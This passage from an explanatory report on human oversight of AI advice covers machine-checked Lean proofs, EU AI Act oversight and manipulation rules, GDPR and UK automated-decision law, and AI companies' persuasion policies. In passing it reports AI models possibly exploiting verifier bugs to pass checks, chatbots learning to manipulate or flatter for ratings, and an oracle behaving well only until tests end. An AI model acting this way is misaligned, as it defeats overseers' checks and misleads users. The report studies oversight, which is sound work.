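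2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed on their own machines.
3. The code proves that exact statement. Two separate tools compared them.
4. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accept the proof. They worked on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code hidden in the original couldn't interfere.

None of these checks requires anyone to follow the argument. Fukui (2026) reports in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that Alpöge himself had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and that nobody had written the argument out for human readers. People could still accept the result, even though they had no reason to trust its source. Andrew Sutherland of MIT lists his own checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). One independent checker got through the whole proof in under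 28 minutes.

The checker could have a flaw. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good that year at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and similar programs. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, although Breitner hadn't seen one do so unasked. Using several checkers by different programmers reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to get past all of them. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof also come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false proof.

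People still have to check that the computer has proved the right thing. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard points out that a natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean gives a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Buzzard also looked at 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main result. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but some readers might have assumed so. Checking a statement can itself be a large job. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, depends on over 10,000 lines of definitions beyond those in Mathlib.

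A check like this can also make a rejection more useful. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, submitted a proof about magic squares to a journal. A reviewer suspected a mistake but, instead of looking for it, suggested writing the proof in Lean. Fukui did so with AI's help and found a claim that the paper relied on but hadn't proved.

### Why most advice has no such check

Suppose an oracle recommends 350 mg of a drug for a 70 kg patient, at 5 mg per kilogram. A computer can check the multiplication, but not whether the scales were accurate, whether 5 mg per kilogram is the right dose, or whether the patient would be better off without the drug. The answers depend on facts about the world and on what the patient wants, which no list of axioms contains. Questions such as whether to leave a job are even harder to check, because people may not agree on what would make an answer correct.

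Parts of an answer can still be checked. The judges in Michael's and Khan's debates could rely on the quotations because software had checked them against the story. But the judges had to decide what the quotations meant, and the debaters chose which ones to show.

People have to check everything else themselves, and they make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats someone who questions a language model as a fallible version of Lean's kernel. Their protection depends on how often a check lets a false claim through even when done correctly, and how often they do the check wrongly. If those rates are at most 20% and 5%, a single check misses a false claim at most 25% of the time, and five independent checks all miss it at most about once in 1,000. But if the oracle supplied the facts for all five, one false fact could make them all fail, and the last four checks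 would add almost no protection.

### What each measure repairs

The table gives a judgement of how each measure affects the three things that a working veto needs.

| Measure | Telling good answers from bad | Willingness to refuse | Alternative to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Little or no help | Often reduce it | None |
| Forced reflection | Unclear | Increases it | The person's own answer, if they give it first |
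| Confidence displays | Help if the figures are accurate | May increase it for doubtful answers | None |
| General warnings | No help | Little effect | None |
| Debate | Helps if the truth is easier to argue | Gives the person a reason to object | A second answer, which may also be bad |
| Machine checking | Nearly complete for the formal statement | Hardly needed, because a failed proof is plainly a failure | None |

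The experiments with chatbots that gave wrong answers used feedback and payment, which also address the first two conditions. The accuracy instruction in the conspiracy experiments improves the answers, not the person's ability to judge them. Oberman's caps and resets limit how much people come to rely on the oracle.

These trials provide little evidence about people who have seen the problem and are afraid to speak up. No participant had a manager waiting for a quick decision, and refusing the advice usually meant clicking a different button. A debate might help an employee in that position by putting the objection on record. A confidence display probably wouldn't help an employee who already doubts the answer.

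In the meal experiment, people without the AI found the right ingredient only 49% of the time on the meals that the AI got wrong. So even if people using the AI had been warned about every bad suggestion, they would still have been wrong about half the time on those meals if they had to rely on their own judgement. A hospital whose doctors do similarly poorly on their own when the AI is wrong might gain more from keeping a specialist on call than from improving what its doctors see on the screen.

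## Laws and company policies that rely on a human veto

Many laws let organisations use AI for serious decisions on the condition that a person can overrule it. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) is one of the most detailed of these rules. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or help officials decide who gets essential services. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

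- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

The fourth item is the veto, and the first three are meant to help people use it well. However, Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of bad recommendations that overseers must catch, or require an organisation to keep a good alternative to the system. Being aware of automation bias also gives limited protection, as Skitka found when she taught students about it. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is checking it.

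The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law can waive this for police and border authorities. Separate checks matter because the second checker helps only by catching false matches that the first one missed. If each checker catches 60% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 16% get past both. If they miss the same ones, 40% get through, the same as with one checker.

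Article 14 covers few of the conversations in which people ask an AI for advice. It applies only to high-risk systems, and a system is classed as high-risk based on its intended use, so the rule does not protect someone who asks a general chatbot whether to leave her husband.

### Most of these duties don't apply yet

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it. The reasons given in the amending law (published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) are delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The table gives the new dates and those for the Act's ban on harmful manipulation.

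| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Applies from 2 February 2025, enforced from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 14, for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling that version without meeting Article 14. A flawed system could therefore stay in use for years with no legal duty to make it easy to oversee.

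The July law also weakened a duty that affects how well people can judge AI advice. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Now they only have to support staff in developing that knowledge, and needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### The ban on manipulative techniques

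Article 14 tries to help people resist bad advice, while Article 5 of the Act bans some ways of overcoming their resistance. According to European Commission guidelines, a practice is illegal under this ban only if it meets four conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. They lead people to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
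4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Breaking the ban can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Recital 29* extends the ban on manipulation to techniques that people recognize but can't resist. It also covers harm that builds up over time, which could matter for someone who takes flattering advice every night for months.

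The manipulation also doesn't have to be intentional. The guidelines mention systems that learn during training to manipulate because doing so earns good ratings from people, as Williams and colleagues' chatbots did. But the guidelines exempt "incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions against reasonably likely significant harm. They aren't binding, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) points out, so courts may disagree about what is prohibited.

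The ban leaves out a lot of bad advice. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that misleads people by making things up, if the provider has told them that this can happen. The experiments on general warnings suggest that such a notice would do little to help people reject a made-up answer. The ban probably also wouldn't cover the chatbot in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop when it hid its attempts to persuade. It changed many people's choices, but buying one popular novel instead of another does no significant harm.

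It may also be hard to show that a system changed someone's decision. When Claude argued for wrong answers in Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz, it caused only about a third of the times people chose them, and nobody could tell which ones. A regulator could use a similar experiment to show that a system distorts decisions in general. That may be enough, because the guidelines ask only for a plausible causal link. In May 2026 the Commission concluded that it was too early to judge how well the Act's bans were working.

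### When a person signs but a score decides

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, people must have safeguards. For exceptions based on a contract or consent, these include at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

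An organisation might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its methods only in broad terms. It said that the details were a trade secret and that lenders made the actual decisions.

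The court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to consumers with low scores. Producing the score could therefore count as an automated decision even though the lender was formally free to ignore it.

The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have a right to an explanation but no way to get one, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had worked it out. The ruling left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

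This test measures reliance, as defined near the start, not how well the lender tells good scores from bad. Suppose a bank receives 100 low scores, 10 of them for people who would repay. An officer who approved 20 of the 100 at random would rely on the scores less, but on average would approve only two of the 10 who would repay and make 18 bad loans. The judgment doesn't specify how often a lender must depart from the scores before it no longer draws strongly on them.

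The rule could still change. The Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, including its article on automated decisions. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in March that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the proposed changes to that article's structure.

### The UK's test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the rules on automated decisions in the UK's version of the GDPR, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

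The two tests could give different results for a loan officer who reads each file carefully and nearly always agrees with the score. In the EU, the score may count as a decision because the bank draws strongly on it. In the UK, the officer's careful reading may count as meaningful involvement even though it rarely changes the outcome. An officer who approves each result without opening the file would probably fail both tests.

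Whether a human is meaningfully involved matters less in the UK, where the new law allows most solely automated decisions but keeps tighter limits for sensitive information such as health data. An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. These particular safeguards don't apply if a human is meaningfully involved. A borrower could therefore be worse off with an attentive reviewer who never finds a mistake than with no reviewer and a right to challenge the result.

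### Green's case against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, reviewed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made without any human involvement. Others stressed that officials must be free to overrule the algorithm, or required their input to be meaningful. Green found that these policies relied on people being able to oversee algorithms, while most of the evidence suggested that they couldn't do it reliably.

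He argues that such policies can be worse than useless, because a government that might otherwise have rejected a flawed algorithm may adopt it if an official will check the results. In 2016, for instance, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score, calculated with a secret commercial formula, that estimated how likely a defendant was to reoffend. The score couldn't determine the sentence and had to come with written warnings. The warnings described the score's weaknesses but didn't correct them.

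Oversight can also shift blame onto the reviewer. In the worked example near the start, the reviewer's name would be on every bad recommendation she let through, although the vendor built the system and her employer chose it and perhaps set how many cases she had to review each hour. Green thinks vendors and agencies can use front-line staff in this way to escape responsibility for the harm their algorithms do.

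He proposes moving the main responsibility for oversight from individual overseers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. The evidence requirement would make the agency test its reviewers before relying on them, but such tests would still miss an oracle that behaved well until they were over.

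### What a human decision-maker can still add

Green's evidence is strongest against the idea that an official will catch a system's ordinary errors. Human oversight also has other purposes, which don't require the official to be more accurate than the system.

One purpose of a human veto is accountability. A named official can be questioned, disciplined or sued, and has to give reasons that others can examine. Holding her accountable is fair only if she had the time, information and authority to decide differently. Otherwise, whoever set up the process should answer for the decision.

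Another safeguard is the right to appeal. An official who checks every case sees mainly what the system shows her, but a person who appeals brings new evidence and a reason to look at it. Suppose a benefits system rejects a claim because it has confused two people with the same name. An official who approves 500 rejections a week might miss the mistake, but the claimant would know at once that the debts on the file aren't hers. However, people rarely challenge mistakes in their favour. To appeal, they also need to know that an automated system was involved and what information it used. That is why the gap that worried the judges in the SCHUFA case mattered.

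People can also correct rare, glaring errors that the system wasn't built to handle. An official doesn't need to be good at predicting who will repay a loan to see that an applicant born in 1990 can't have defaulted in 1985. A persuasive oracle makes such errors harder to correct if it can explain them away, but the official can easily check a date of birth without the oracle.

These arguments support keeping a person involved, but they don't justify using a worse algorithm because someone will be watching it.

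### How AI companies treat persuasion

Large AI companies publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities to test for and the precautions each would require. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, listed persuasion. At the highest of its four risk levels, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, so a human veto would offer almost no protection. In 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasiveness just inside the second-lowest level.

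OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. The revised framework reserves these categories for abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be new, measurable, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria. It instead addresses persuasion through its rules for how its models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

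This has some support, because most of the AI's effect on political opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded within months, but fading doesn't undo decisions people have already made. The change also means that a high score on a persuasion test no longer triggers precautions under the framework. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block its release, which fills part of this gap. But the promise covers what a model tends to do, not how persuasive it could be if someone instructed it to manipulate people.

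Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new category covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in ways that could lead to severe harm. King, writing for the company in March 2026, called the category exploratory and said it was added because, as AI becomes part of everyday life, people need to know that nobody can misuse it to manipulate them. The company tests models such as Gemini 3 Pro with the methods from its manipulation experiments. It has published the materials so that others can repeat the work, and plans to study audio, video and AI agents next.

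Google DeepMind's category covers misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model against other people. A chatbot that misleads its users because they reward it for agreeing with them is a different problem, and a company that tests carefully for misuse could still miss it.

EU rules have since narrowed the difference between the two companies. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Both OpenAI and Google signed it. The code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most advanced models. It defines this risk as manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, so it would cover a campaign to mislead voters or a minister, but probably not a chatbot that talks one person into a bad mortgage. According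 to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of the Act's rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026.
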